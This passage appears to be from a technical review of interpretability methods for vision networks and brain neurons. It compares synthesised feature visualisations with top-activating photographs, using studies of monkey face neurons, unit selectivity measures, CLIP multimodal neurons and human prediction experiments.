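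Gu and colleagues also replaced the synthesised image with something closer to a photograph: the edited pictures mentioned earlier, decoded from altered activations. To make one feature stronger or weaker, they changed a real photograph's activations as follows:

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

Here z is the feature's activation at one patch of the photograph and w is its direction. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the feature, and values above 1 strengthen it. For one feature, the top photographs showed birds with pale tails, so the feature could have been tracking the colour, the pose or birds in flight. Strengthening it turned the tail whiter, which suggested that the feature tracked colour.

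They also added these pictures to the AI model's sheets of high- and low-activation photographs in the prediction test described earlier. The model's accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points in seven of eight combinations of network and photograph collection. In the eighth, DINOv3 (a recent vision transformer) on ImageNet, it fell by 0.7 points. Each result is based on 5,000 pairs of photographs, so chance alone would move it by about 0.6 points, and the smallest changes mean little.

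When the model otherwise saw only high-activation photographs, adding the edited pictures lowered its accuracy on ImageNet with DINOv3 from 74.7 to 71.4 per cent. One possible reason is that the edits moved individual features' activation in the intended direction only 64 per cent of the time.

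## Does a face neuron respond to faces or to features that faces contain?

When a unit's top photographs and its synthesised image both show faces, two readings are still possible. On the category reading, the unit represents "face", so it responds to any face, whatever it looks like. On the feature reading, the unit responds to certain shapes and textures, and faces activate it because they usually contain those features.

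Faces can rank highest whether a neuron responds to faces or to features that faces contain, because faces are the images most likely to contain those features. Weaker responses to other objects don't settle the question either. Neuroscientists have long known that face cells respond somewhat to clocks and round fruit, but as long as faces produce a stronger response, someone can still argue that the cells respond to faces and that a clock merely resembles one. That argument would be much harder to defend if an image that nobody would call a face activated the cell as strongly as a face does.

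### Evolving images for monkey neurons

Bardon and colleagues looked for such images using cells in living monkeys. They used XDream, a program that searches without gradients, because backpropagation requires knowing the network's weights, and nobody knows the weights in a monkey's brain. An image generator produces a set of pictures, which look like noise at first, and electrodes record how fast a cell fires as the monkey views each one. The program keeps the pictures that produced the most firing and varies them to make the next set. The generator can draw objects only roughly, but it isn't limited to real objects, so the search can end at something that is not a face.

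To decide which cells were face neurons, the team computed a selectivity index for each one:

FSI = (r_face − r_other) / (r_face + r_other)

Each r is the cell's average firing rate for that kind of picture, minus its background rate. An index of 0.5 means that faces produce three times the response that other objects do, and a negative index usually means that other objects produce more. The index can exceed 1 if other objects push the cell's firing below its background rate. The index that Baek and colleagues used for untrained networks has the same abbreviation, but it divides by the spread of the responses instead of their sum.

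The team counted a neuron as a face neuron if it had an index above 0.5 and lay in the central part of the inferior temporal cortex. They excluded a region further back, where cells often have a high index but respond to single eyes. This left 39 images evolved from face neurons in four monkeys, which the team compared with 47 images evolved from neurons with an index below zero.

The evolved images activated the face neurons as strongly as photographs of faces did, and sometimes more strongly. One cell fired 26 times a second for human faces, 18 times for monkey faces and 64 times for the images evolved for it.

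### Six tests on people

The team then recruited people online to judge the images in six tests. In three of them, participants described each image in one word, chose one of five category labels for it, or picked which of two photographs looked more like it. In the other three, they clicked on the mouth (guessing if unsure), answered whether the image contained a face, or rated its "faceness" from 1 to 5.

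| Test | Photographs of faces | Faces redrawn by the generator | Evolved from face neurons | Evolved from non-face neurons | Photographs of other objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described as "face" | 7% | 30% | 4% | 2% | – |
| Labelled "face" when that was an option | 97% | nearly always | 44% | 27% | – |
| Face photograph picked as more similar | – | – | 68% | 56% | – |
| Spread of clicks on "the mouth" (entropy) | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
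| "Is there a face?" Yes | 94% | 84% | 19% | 11% | 5% |
| Faceness rating | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The 4 per cent in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rarely describe even a photograph of a face as "face". They think of "woman", "man" or "girl" first. The most common word for the images from face neurons was "monkey", at 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the images from non-face neurons. The last two tests are stronger evidence because people were asked about faces directly. They reported a face in images evolved from face neurons only about one time in five.

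An evolved image might fail to look like a face only because the generator can't draw one. To check this, the team found the closest image the generator could produce to each of ten face photographs. People still recognised these redrawn faces, so the generator could draw a recognisable face and the search had ended on something else. The control doesn't show that the search would have found a face if a cell preferred one, because the search had to rely on noisy firing rates and limited recording time. But the argument requires only an image that excites the cell as strongly as a face does and doesn't look like one, even if a better image exists.

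In most of the tests, people judged the images evolved for face neurons slightly more face-like than those evolved for non-face neurons. Among 131 natural images, face neurons also tended to fire more for those with higher faceness ratings, with an average correlation of 0.44. The more face-selective a neuron was, the more closely its firing followed the ratings, even among objects that weren't faces. The evolved images broke this pattern because they produced some of the highest firing rates but had ratings close to those of ordinary objects.

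Bardon and colleagues conclude that face neurons are tuned to visual features that correlate with faces but also occur elsewhere. On this view, a jack-o'-lantern activates a face neuron to the extent that it has those features, whether or not it counts as a face.

### The case for the category reading

One difficulty the paper raises with this conclusion is that the cells belonged to monkeys but the judges were human, and a monkey might see a face where a person does not. This possibility is worth taking seriously because people often answered "monkey". However, people rated photographs of monkey faces at least 3, about twice as high as the evolved images, so the evolved images did not look like ordinary monkey faces to them.

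The other difficulty is that many cells together might represent the category, even if each one responds only to features. Some of the recordings also picked up several neighbouring cells at once. An image evolved from such a recording could be a compromise between the images that most excite each cell, and might look less like a face than any of those images.

The strongest reply is that Bardon and colleagues set too strict a standard when they expect a neuron that represents the category to respond only to faces. The output unit for bell peppers, described earlier, was trained to identify bell peppers, yet it also responds strongly to some images that look like noise. If that unit is still the network's bell pepper detector, then a strong response to one strange image can't show that a cell is not a face detector.

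This reply shifts the question from what activates a cell to what the cell is for. Bardon and colleagues accept that face neurons may well detect faces, and they point out that testing this would require interfering with the cells. The cells could therefore respond to features while the brain uses those cells to find faces. Their experiment does show that we can't conclude a cell responds strongly only to faces just because it responds more strongly to faces than to the other objects tested.

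### How selective are supposed object detectors?

In an artificial network, researchers can measure a unit's selectivity over hundreds of thousands of images instead of a few dozen. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* for 5,210 units and channels in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet, using 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly. They compared several measures of selectivity and found that these often gave conflicting results for the same unit.

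The clearest example is unit 1199 in the layer fc6, which seems to respond to monarch butterflies:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of the unit's top 60 photographs that show monarchs | 98% |
| Selectivity index for monarchs (same formula as the monkey study's) | 0.92 |
| Share of all 1,241 monarch photographs that reach the top 60 | 5% |
| Share of monarch photographs that give an activation of zero | 6% |
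| Maximum informedness | 0.82 |

Monarch photographs are spread over the unit's whole range of activations, down to zero, even though the first two scores suggest an almost perfect butterfly detector. The unit also easily meets an earlier team's criterion for an object detector, which was that at least three quarters of a unit's top 60 images show the same thing.

The index is a poor guide because it compares only averages. A unit with an activation of 10 for one face in ten and zero for every other image has an index of exactly 1, the same as a perfect detector. In the layer fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues tested had an index above 0.9 for some category. The monkey study's cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a fairly loose test for a face neuron, and it isn't surprising that cells selected this way also respond to other things.

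Informedness is a better measure because it counts both kinds of error:

informedness = hit rate − false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of butterflies above a threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images above it. Maximum informedness is the value at the best threshold. A perfect detector scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. The butterfly unit's 0.82 is high, but Gale and colleagues reject the label "object detector" partly because over 99 per cent of the images above its best threshold show something else. (Their other figures imply slightly less, which makes no practical difference.)

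That percentage depends heavily on how rare monarchs are, and they make up only about one in 580 images in the collection. Suppose a unit is active for 90 per cent of the monarchs and 8 per cent of the other images, which also gives an informedness of 0.82. It would have about 1,100 hits and 57,600 false alarms, so 98 per cent of the images above the threshold would not be monarchs. That share would be far lower in a collection where every third image was a monarch.

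The 2012 face neuron had that advantage, because 35 per cent of its test images were faces. Its accuracy of 81.7 per cent means that its informedness can't have been above about 0.72 at any threshold the team tried, even if all its errors were false alarms. By this measure the butterfly unit is more selective than the face neuron, though the comparison is rough because the two networks were tested on different images.

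Gale and colleagues regard the meaning of "detector" as partly a matter of terminology, but suggest that a unit might reasonably count as one if some threshold gives more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. The imaginary face unit from the discussion of top-activating photographs meets this standard in the 2012 mix of images. It fails in the collection with 37 faces, where a threshold that detects half of the faces would also produce about 1,650 false alarms, even though its informedness is about 0.6 in both cases. A report on a face neuron should therefore give the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the share of faces in the collection.

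The study can't rule out face detectors, because it tested only the 1,000 ImageNet categories and none of them is "face". A channel that responded to every human face, as channel 151 of the webcam network seemed to, would not score well for any of those categories. Likewise, a perfect detector of dogs' faces would be a poor detector of any one breed. So the finding that no hidden unit separates its category cleanly could mean that the units respond to features or to categories missing from the list.

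The team also used an image generator to synthesise 100 images for each unit, and asked at least five people whether the images in each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 per cent of the viewers said yes for 59 per cent of the output units, but for only 4 per cent of the channels in conv5 and 3 per cent of the units in fc6. Even for those few channels and units, the object people named often differed from what the photographs suggested. People named "dogs" for one conv5 channel, and the photograph that activated it most did show a dog, but the category with the highest average activation was "monitor".

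### Photographs, drawings and written names

The best evidence for a more abstract kind of neuron comes from the image-and-caption network CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) describe a neuron that responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". They compare it to the Halle Berry cell in the human brain.

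By contrast, a face unit in GoogLeNet, which was trained on ImageNet categories rather than captions, responds to photographs of people's faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. This fits well with the view that the unit responds to features that faces contain, since a line drawing is still recognisable as a face but lacks skin, shading and much of the texture.

Drawings are a weaker test than written names, because a drawing can preserve the layout of a face. In *Face identity selectivity in the deep neural network and human brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied a network trained to recognise people from photographs. They selected the units whose activations differed between 50 celebrities, then tested whether a classifier could use those activations to tell the celebrities apart. It still could, though less accurately, when the faces were cartoons, upside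 down, or reduced to patches of pure black and white. It could barely distinguish between categories of objects that weren't faces. These results concern groups of units, but they suggest that a network can generalise from photographs to drawings using visual features alone.

Spider-Man's mask and the printed word "spider" share no arrangement of light and dark. On the feature reading, the neuron must therefore respond to a list of features, including the pattern of the mask, the shape of a spider and certain letters. This may be literally true, but only their subject connects these features, so the subject is the most useful description of the neuron.

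Goh and colleagues studied a neuron for Donald Trump in more detail to find out how selective such a neuron is. They collected about 650 images from across its range of activations and sorted them by hand into categories. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent were related to Trump. At lower levels, the neuron also responded to people he had worked with, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. It also responds to caricatures of Trump and to hats with his campaign slogan.

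Trump's face is one of several things that activate this neuron, and a hat can activate it with no face in the picture. The neuron is therefore more abstract than a detector of eyes and noses, but it doesn't detect a category of faces either. The researchers avoid the term "concept neuron" because it could encourage people to read too much into these units. They compare them instead to topics, which include whatever tends to appear together in text. CLIP's training makes this plausible, because a photograph, a cartoon and a campaign hat may all have captions containing the same name.

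The role of faces in another CLIP neuron depends on how strongly the neuron activates. It responds most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols from a part of Africa. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

Neurons for individual people are also the exception in CLIP, which represents most of the people it recognises by a combination of neurons. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, reports that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. This supports the reply that many units together can represent a category. Failing to find a face neuron would therefore not show that a network has no representation of faces.

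### The most active image and the most face-like one

The monkey study found that a cell can respond very strongly to an image that people don't see as a face. Bladon and Bent (2026) found a milder version of the same result in a computer model of the human brain. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, they synthesised images for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. The model, TRIBE v2, predicts a scanner's measurements of brain activity from the activations of a network trained on video.

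Their program used the Fourier method, without an image generator, to search for an image that would raise the predicted activity in the face area while keeping the average over the rest of the cortex low. They ran it from five random starts for each of seven brain regions, with the same settings. All five images for the face area contained something like eyes, a nose or the outline of a jaw. The images for a region that responds to motion showed streaks, and those for a region that responds to scenes showed straight lines.

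The synthesised image with the highest predicted activity in the face area scored 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and −0.02 for random noise. The ratio of about four to one between the synthesised image and the photograph is uncertain because the comparison used only one photograph. The image with the highest activity also wasn't clearly the most face-like of the set. In the published figure, Bladon and Bent replaced one of the five images with the clearest face their program had ever produced, as they state in the caption. They recommend looking at several results before choosing a representative image, because the one with the highest activity may be harder to recognise.

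This is reasonable advice for making an illustration, but it weakens the image as evidence. In the monkey study, people reported a face in 11 per cent of cases even for images evolved from non-face neurons. Suppose one synthesised image in ten looks like a face, whatever the target. The chance of getting at least one is then 41 per cent in five attempts and 96 per cent in thirty. If a researcher makes thirty images and publishes the most face-like one, the reader learns very little from its resemblance to a face.

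Choosing images by eye also favours the category reading. An image that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't look like a face would support the feature reading. If a researcher discards such images in favour of clearer faces, the remaining images will tend to support the category reading whether or not it is correct.

The problem is limited here because the figure also shows the other images for the face area, and the comparison between regions doesn't depend on a single picture. Researchers could avoid the problem by publishing every result with its activation, or by setting a selection rule before the search. They could also ask people who don't know the targets to sort the images by region. If those people matched the images to the face area much more often than chance, the resemblance would no longer depend on the researchers' own judgement.

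Bladon and Bent did not test their images on real brains, so their results describe the model. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used a different model and tested its images on people. Their images for the face area contained recognisable parts of faces. When two people viewed these in a scanner, the face area responded significantly more strongly in both than it did to images synthesised for other regions. In a second experiment, images based on the average predictions for four people had the same effect in four others. The images therefore contain something the real face area responds to, but the results don't show whether it is the category or the features, because the main comparison was with other synthesised images and the images for the face area looked partly like faces.

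## Which kind of picture helps people predict what a unit will do?

A person who has understood a unit from a picture should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new image. Researchers can therefore compare top-activating photographs with synthesised images by showing people one kind or the other, asking them to predict the unit's responses to new images, and counting the correct answers. A picture that looks meaningful but leads to wrong predictions scores badly.

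In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) report what they believe were the first such experiments on units in a network's middle layers. They included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised when people did better with them than with synthesised images.

### Choosing between two photographs

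The team studied channels of GoogLeNet, measuring each channel's activation as its average over all positions, and synthesised images with the method from *Feature Visualization*. In each trial, a participant saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a channel very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. The screen also showed nine reference pictures with very high activations on one side and nine with very low activations on the other. These were either all photographs or all synthesised images, which can be optimised for low activation as easily as for high.

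Ten people took part in the first experiment. They were right in 92 per cent of trials with photographs as references and 82 per cent with synthesised images. Without references, they did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they were right, they were more often very confident with photographs than with synthesised images, and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

These percentages include lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a share k of trials and has a 50 per cent chance of guessing correctly in the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2. An accuracy of 92 per cent then means knowing the answer in 84 per cent of trials, and 82 per cent means knowing it in 64 per cent.

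A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many references they saw:

| References | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nine high, nine low | 92% | 82% |
| Experiment 2: nine high, nine low | 91% | 72% |
| Experiment 2: one high, none low | 73% | 64% |

The paper's abstract gives 65 per cent for the last figure. Photographs also led in the two other arrangements, which used either nine high-activation pictures alone or one picture of each kind. The size of the lead is less certain than its direction. With the same arrangement of eighteen references, photographs led by 10 percentage points in one experiment and 19 in the other. Almost all of that difference came from a lower score for synthesised images in the latter.

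People who knew convolutional networks, including some who had worked with synthesised images, did no better than lay people. The team also compared randomly chosen channels with channels hand-picked for their clear pictures, mostly from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked channels, but the difference wasn't significant with either kind of reference image. This offers some reassurance that published examples are not wildly unrepresentative, though a test with ten people could easily miss a small difference.

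Participants can answer correctly in this test without understanding the channel precisely. Suppose the channel responds to snouts, and the test photographs show a dog and a tractor. A participant will choose the dog whether they think the channel responds to snouts, faces, fur or dogs. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the right image, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it.

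### Covering part of a photograph

After reviewers and audiences commented on the first paper, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed an experiment to test the claim that synthesised images show only what causes the activation, which can't be tested with a choice between a dog and a tractor. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), they reasoned that someone who knows what causes an activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the image disappears.

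They again used GoogLeNet. For each trial, they took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and tried covering it with a plain square, 90 pixels on each side, at every possible position. They kept two copies, one with the square where it lowered the activation most and one with the square where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation. The team recruited 323 people online and used the answers of 50 in each of five conditions:

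- nine synthesised images as references
- nine top-activating photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthesised images
- nine photographs with everything blurred except the patch that mattered most to the channel
- no references at all

The blurred photographs were meant to combine the familiarity of real images with a direct indication of which part made the unit respond. The team chose the patch to leave sharp using the same covering procedure as for the test images.

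| Basis for the choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without references | 60% |
| People with synthesised images | 67% |
| People with photographs, the mixture or blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| Fixed rule: keep the main object visible | 63% |
| Fixed rule: cover the more uniform area | 63% |

The abstract gives 68 per cent for synthesised images. All four kinds of reference helped significantly compared with none, and no kind was significantly better than another. The mixture had no advantage, although it was the closest of the five conditions to the usual practice of showing both kinds of picture. But the total stayed at nine pictures, so this result shows the effect of replacing some photographs with synthesised images, not of adding synthesised images to the full set of photographs.

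The last two rows of the table help explain how people can reach 60 per cent without references. Covering a patch of sky usually matters less than covering an animal, whatever the channel responds to. For the rule about the main object, three authors judged each pair by eye and had no clear preference in about a third of the trials. The better of the two rules scored within about 4 percentage points of people who had references.

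Carelessness among participants probably doesn't explain the low scores. The two first authors took the whole test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the people recruited online. Difficulty varied greatly between channels. A channel that seemed to respond to yellow and black together was easy, while participants did worse than chance on another. Participants tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

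This experiment doesn't support the claim that synthesised images show causes better than photographs do, but it is only limited evidence against it. Even the blurred photographs had no advantage, although the researchers had used the actual effects of covering to choose which areas stayed sharp. If such a direct hint doesn't help, the test may leave little room for any kind of reference image to do better than the others.

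The squares are also too coarse to test some distinctions. In many photographs of a dog, a square large enough to hide the snout would also hide the eyes. A participant who thinks the unit responds to faces and one who thinks it responds to snouts would then give the same answer, so having the more exact idea wouldn't improve a participant's score. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that the squares' fixed size and shape limit how precisely they can cover the important part.

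### Do photographs help because they resemble the test?

Both experiments tested people on photographs, which may favour photographs as references. A top-activating photograph of a dog on grass resembles another photograph of a dog on grass in colour, lighting and background, as well as in the feature that activates the channel. A synthesised image has much less in common with the test photograph. Borowski and colleagues replied to this objection that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand its behaviour on natural images. They added that, according to supporters of synthesised images, these images should show more precisely what a unit responds to because they are free from the limits of real photographs.

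The reply is convincing about which kind of picture best helps people predict a unit's response to photographs. It doesn't settle which kind gives a more accurate idea of what an image must contain to activate the unit, since people might predict well by judging a photograph's overall resemblance to the pictures they were shown.

A later study shows how far resemblance alone can go. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants in the two-photograph test with a program. The program uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had fitted to human judgements. For a test photograph q, it computes

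Δ(q) = average similarity of q to the high references − average similarity of q to the low references

and then the probability of choosing correctly:

p = σ( α (Δ(q₊) − Δ(q₋)) )

Here q₊ is the test photograph with the high activation and q₋ is the one with the low activation. σ turns any number into a probability, with 0.5 for zero, and α is a constant that sets the program's confidence. Suppose q₊ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the high references and 0.3 to the low ones, while q₋ has 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ is 0.3 for q₊ and −0.1 for q₋, so the program favours the right answer without any information about which feature activates the unit.

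The program's scores, averaged over 20 trials per unit, had a correlation of 0.80 with the scores of human participants. Each human score came from only about 30 answers, and the team estimated that the resulting noise would limit any method to a correlation of about 0.82. From the units not yet tested on people, the team then picked the 42 that the program rated easiest and the 42 it rated hardest in each of two networks. In a new experiment, 236 participants did much better on the units rated easy.

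This shows that the test requires nothing more than judging overall resemblance, though it doesn't prove that people also answer that way. The occlusion experiment fits this explanation. Its two test images were copies of the same photograph, so they resembled the references about equally, and the advantage of photographs disappeared. The advantage may also have disappeared because that test was harder.

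The program also did better than chance on a network with random weights, whose units seemed to depend heavily on colour. A unit can therefore be easy to predict without responding to anything as specific as a face.

People can also find the right answer by elimination. If the low-activation references all show corn and so does one of the test photographs, they can choose the other one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by replacing the high-activation references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Without elimination, accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, but participants were right in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer.

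Comparisons between networks can change when each score is measured against its own baseline. In an earlier study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer 80, but the transformer was about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. Elimination can't be the whole reason photographs helped people more than synthesised images did, because in the second experiment of 2020 photographs also led when people saw no low-activation references.

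### More networks and less extreme photographs

The early experiments used one network and one synthesis method, whose settings had been chosen for that network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants. Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did in all seven networks tested with both. People shown photographs were right in roughly 80 per cent of trials for every network.

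The 2023 team set the length of the search and the strength of the diversity term separately for each unit. They accepted a synthesised image only if it activated the unit at least as strongly as the strongest photograph. The lower scores therefore can't be due to a failure to find strong inputs.

One of the networks was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which should make its synthesised images cleaner. These images helped people significantly more than those from the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs from the robust network still helped far more. The usual synthesis method produced no coherent images for the two vision transformers. The team left out an alternative method because one of its steps adds large amounts of random noise, which makes it partly a random search, so the transformer results come from photographs alone.

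All of these scores depend on test photographs from the very top and bottom of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues chose such photographs to find the best performance that the pictures could support, and warned that less extreme ones might give a different result. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the high test photograph from the 99th percentile of activations, with a correspondingly less extreme low one. Accuracy with synthesised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with reference photographs dropped sharply, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

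An image at the 99th percentile can activate a unit far less than the reference pictures do. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so the top 1 per cent of its images has room for about ten whole classes. For the imaginary face unit, in the collection with only 37 faces among 37,000 images, an image at the 99th percentile would be a face only about once in 80 times. Someone who had correctly learned "faces" from the references would nearly always have to guess between two photographs without a face.

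To check whether the harder test was unfair in this way, the researchers looked at the distribution of activations. They found one smooth peak that tapers off, with no separate bump for the strongest images, and concluded that the less extreme photographs probably activate a unit for similar reasons. But the imaginary unit's activations would also form one smooth curve, because 37 faces are too few to make a visible bump. The kind of image can also change further down the ranking, as it did for Oikarinen and Weng's snow and skiing channel. The harder test therefore fairly measures how well people can predict a unit in general, but a low score doesn't mean they misunderstood what activates it most.

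GoogLeNet's units may also be unusually easy to predict. In the 2024 study, Zimmermann and colleagues applied their program, with photographs as references, to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 80 to 91 per cent, and GoogLeNet's was the highest. Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet tended to have lower scores. Most of the variation between networks came from the least predictable units, while the most predictable ones scored about 95 per cent in nearly every network.

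### Testing sparse autoencoder features on people

The directions found by sparse autoencoders, called features, should be easier to predict than single units if they separate unrelated kinds of input. The 2024 program's scores were mixed. In one layer of GoogLeNet, where the original channels already scored 91 per cent, the features scored about the same. In a less predictable layer of ResNet-50, the average rose from 85 per cent for the channels to as much as 92 per cent for the features. The team had checked the program's scores against people's results for units, but not for sparse autoencoder features.

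Colin and colleagues tested such features on people, using six vision transformers. They dropped the choice between two photographs so that participants could not answer by elimination. Each participant saw a synthesised image made with MACO and nine top-activating photographs, each with a heatmap. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In another, they described the feature in words. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

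To score a click, the researchers ranked the pixels in the new photograph by their values on its heatmap. They rescaled the ranks so that a click on a pixel with the average value scores 50 and a click on the highest scores 100. For example, if the average value lies at the 70th percentile, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from there to the top and scores 75. The rescaling makes it fair to compare a feature that is active in one small spot with one that is active over half the image.

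The typical score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for a transformer of similar size trained with labels. People can therefore predict where many of these features will be active, including in networks for which earlier synthesis methods had failed. But participants always saw the synthesised image and the photographs together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The heatmaps may also explain much of their success. People did better on networks whose features were active in small, well-defined areas, but six networks are too few to rule out other explanations.

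Newer synthesis methods have had a more limited test. In a pilot study, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared MACO with EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer on 100 sparse autoencoder features. Four people and two AI models described what each set of four synthesised images had in common, without knowing which method had produced them, and rated how clear the common element was from 1 to 4. Both the people and the AI models rated EnergyDPS highest.

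These ratings measure whether the images seem to have a clear shared meaning. The raters did not predict activations, and the study did not include photographs for comparison. Clarity can be a poor guide to accuracy. In a study by Colin and colleagues, participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but people scored lowest on that network when they had to point to where a feature would be active.

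## Do the pictures show how the network processes photographs, and whether it uses the unit?

A synthesised image may activate a unit through a path in the network that photographs never activate. Suppose a face unit adds up the activations of two units in the layer below, h₁ and h₂. Faces in photographs raise h₁ to 5 and leave h₂ near zero, but some pattern that never appears in photographs would raise h₂ to 50. Searching for the image that activates the face unit most would tend to produce that pattern. The image would be a correct result, but it would show what activates h₂, while the face unit's response to photographs depends on h₁.

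In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Bilodeau and colleagues (2023) tested whether something like this happens in Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

They used output units because what each one should respond to is known in advance. If the image synthesised for the "cat" unit shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

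To compare two images in one layer, the team ranked the layer's units by activation for each image and computed Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between unit i's two ranks. The result is 1 if the order is the same for both images, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four units have activations of 9, 4, 2 and 0 for one photograph and 5, 6, 1 and 0 for another, only the top two swap places, and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Ranks ignore the overall strength of the activations. This is useful here because synthesised images usually produce much higher activations than photographs.

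The correlation means little by itself, since any two images have something in common. The team therefore measured two baselines, the average correlation between photographs of the same class and between photographs of different classes, and placed the synthesised images on a scale between them:

score = (ρ_synthesised − ρ_different) / (ρ_same − ρ_different)

Here ρ_synthesised compares synthesised images with photographs of their own class. If ρ_synthesised were 0.32, the correlation for different classes were 0.30 and the correlation for the same class were 0.50, the score would be 0.1.

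Comparing every pair of validation photographs in all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years. The team instead picked ten classes at random, synthesised ten images for each, and computed the correlation for a fraction of the pairs.

The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the images synthesised for a class were about as different from photographs of that class as photographs of other classes were. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

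This result is hardest to interpret in the early layers. They respond mainly to edges and colours, so two photographs of cats may not be much more alike there than photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and calculating the score then means dividing by a small difference. The team left out the few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01, but a low score is still less surprising in an early layer than halfway through the network.

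A reviewer asked whether the synthesised images scored badly only because they look unlike the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which has only things outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than synthesised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. They concluded that a simple shift in the kind of image can't explain the result unless the shift is much larger for synthesised images than for NINCO.

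However, these baselines pair two photographs from the same unusual collection, while the main test pairs an unusual image with an ordinary one. Comparing line drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be closer to the main test. If the drawings also scored near zero in the early layers, a low score there would not be a sign that an image misrepresents the unit.

Top-activating photographs pass this test because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing may be why people predict a unit's activations better from photographs than from synthesised images. But they point out that a synthesised image can pass the test and still include things that merely accompany what the unit responds to, such as cows for a unit that responds only to grass.

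The published test covers output units of one network. For a face neuron in a middle layer, a researcher could compare how the layers below it respond to the synthesised image and to photographs of faces, using photographs of other things as the lower baseline.

### Channels that no photograph activates

Some channels are silent, meaning their activation is zero for every image in the network's training set. Such a channel can still have a synthesised image. In an earlier version of their paper, Geirhos and colleagues show a row of images for nine units, four silent and five working, and identify the silent ones in a footnote.

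A detailed synthesised image is therefore no evidence that a unit ever responds to a photograph. A researcher who ranks photographs can spot a silent channel by checking the activations, because even the top photograph has an activation of zero. This is a good reason to print the activation next to each photograph, and to give the synthesised image's activation on the same scale.

Someone could also deliberately alter a network so that its synthesised images mislead.

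### What the best image leaves open

The same paper contains a mathematical argument about what synthesised images can guarantee. In it, a unit is a function f that turns any image, with pixel values between 0 and 1, into an activation between 0 and 1. A perfect search finds the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. Geirhos and colleagues call the method reliable if someone can use this information to predict f(x) for any new image x. They consider three versions of this task, from hardest to easiest: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it within a small error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest.

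Here is a small example with faces. Let x be the share of a face that is visible in an image, from 0 to 1, and take two units:

| Share of the face visible | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A: x⁴ | 0 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Unit B: 1 − (1 − x)⁴ | 0 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |

Both units have the same highest activation, for a whole face, and the same lowest activation, for no face, so all four facts are identical for the two units. But when half the face is visible, unit A hardly responds and unit B is close to its maximum. A prediction based on the four facts must be the same for both units, so it will be wrong by at least 0.44 for one of them.

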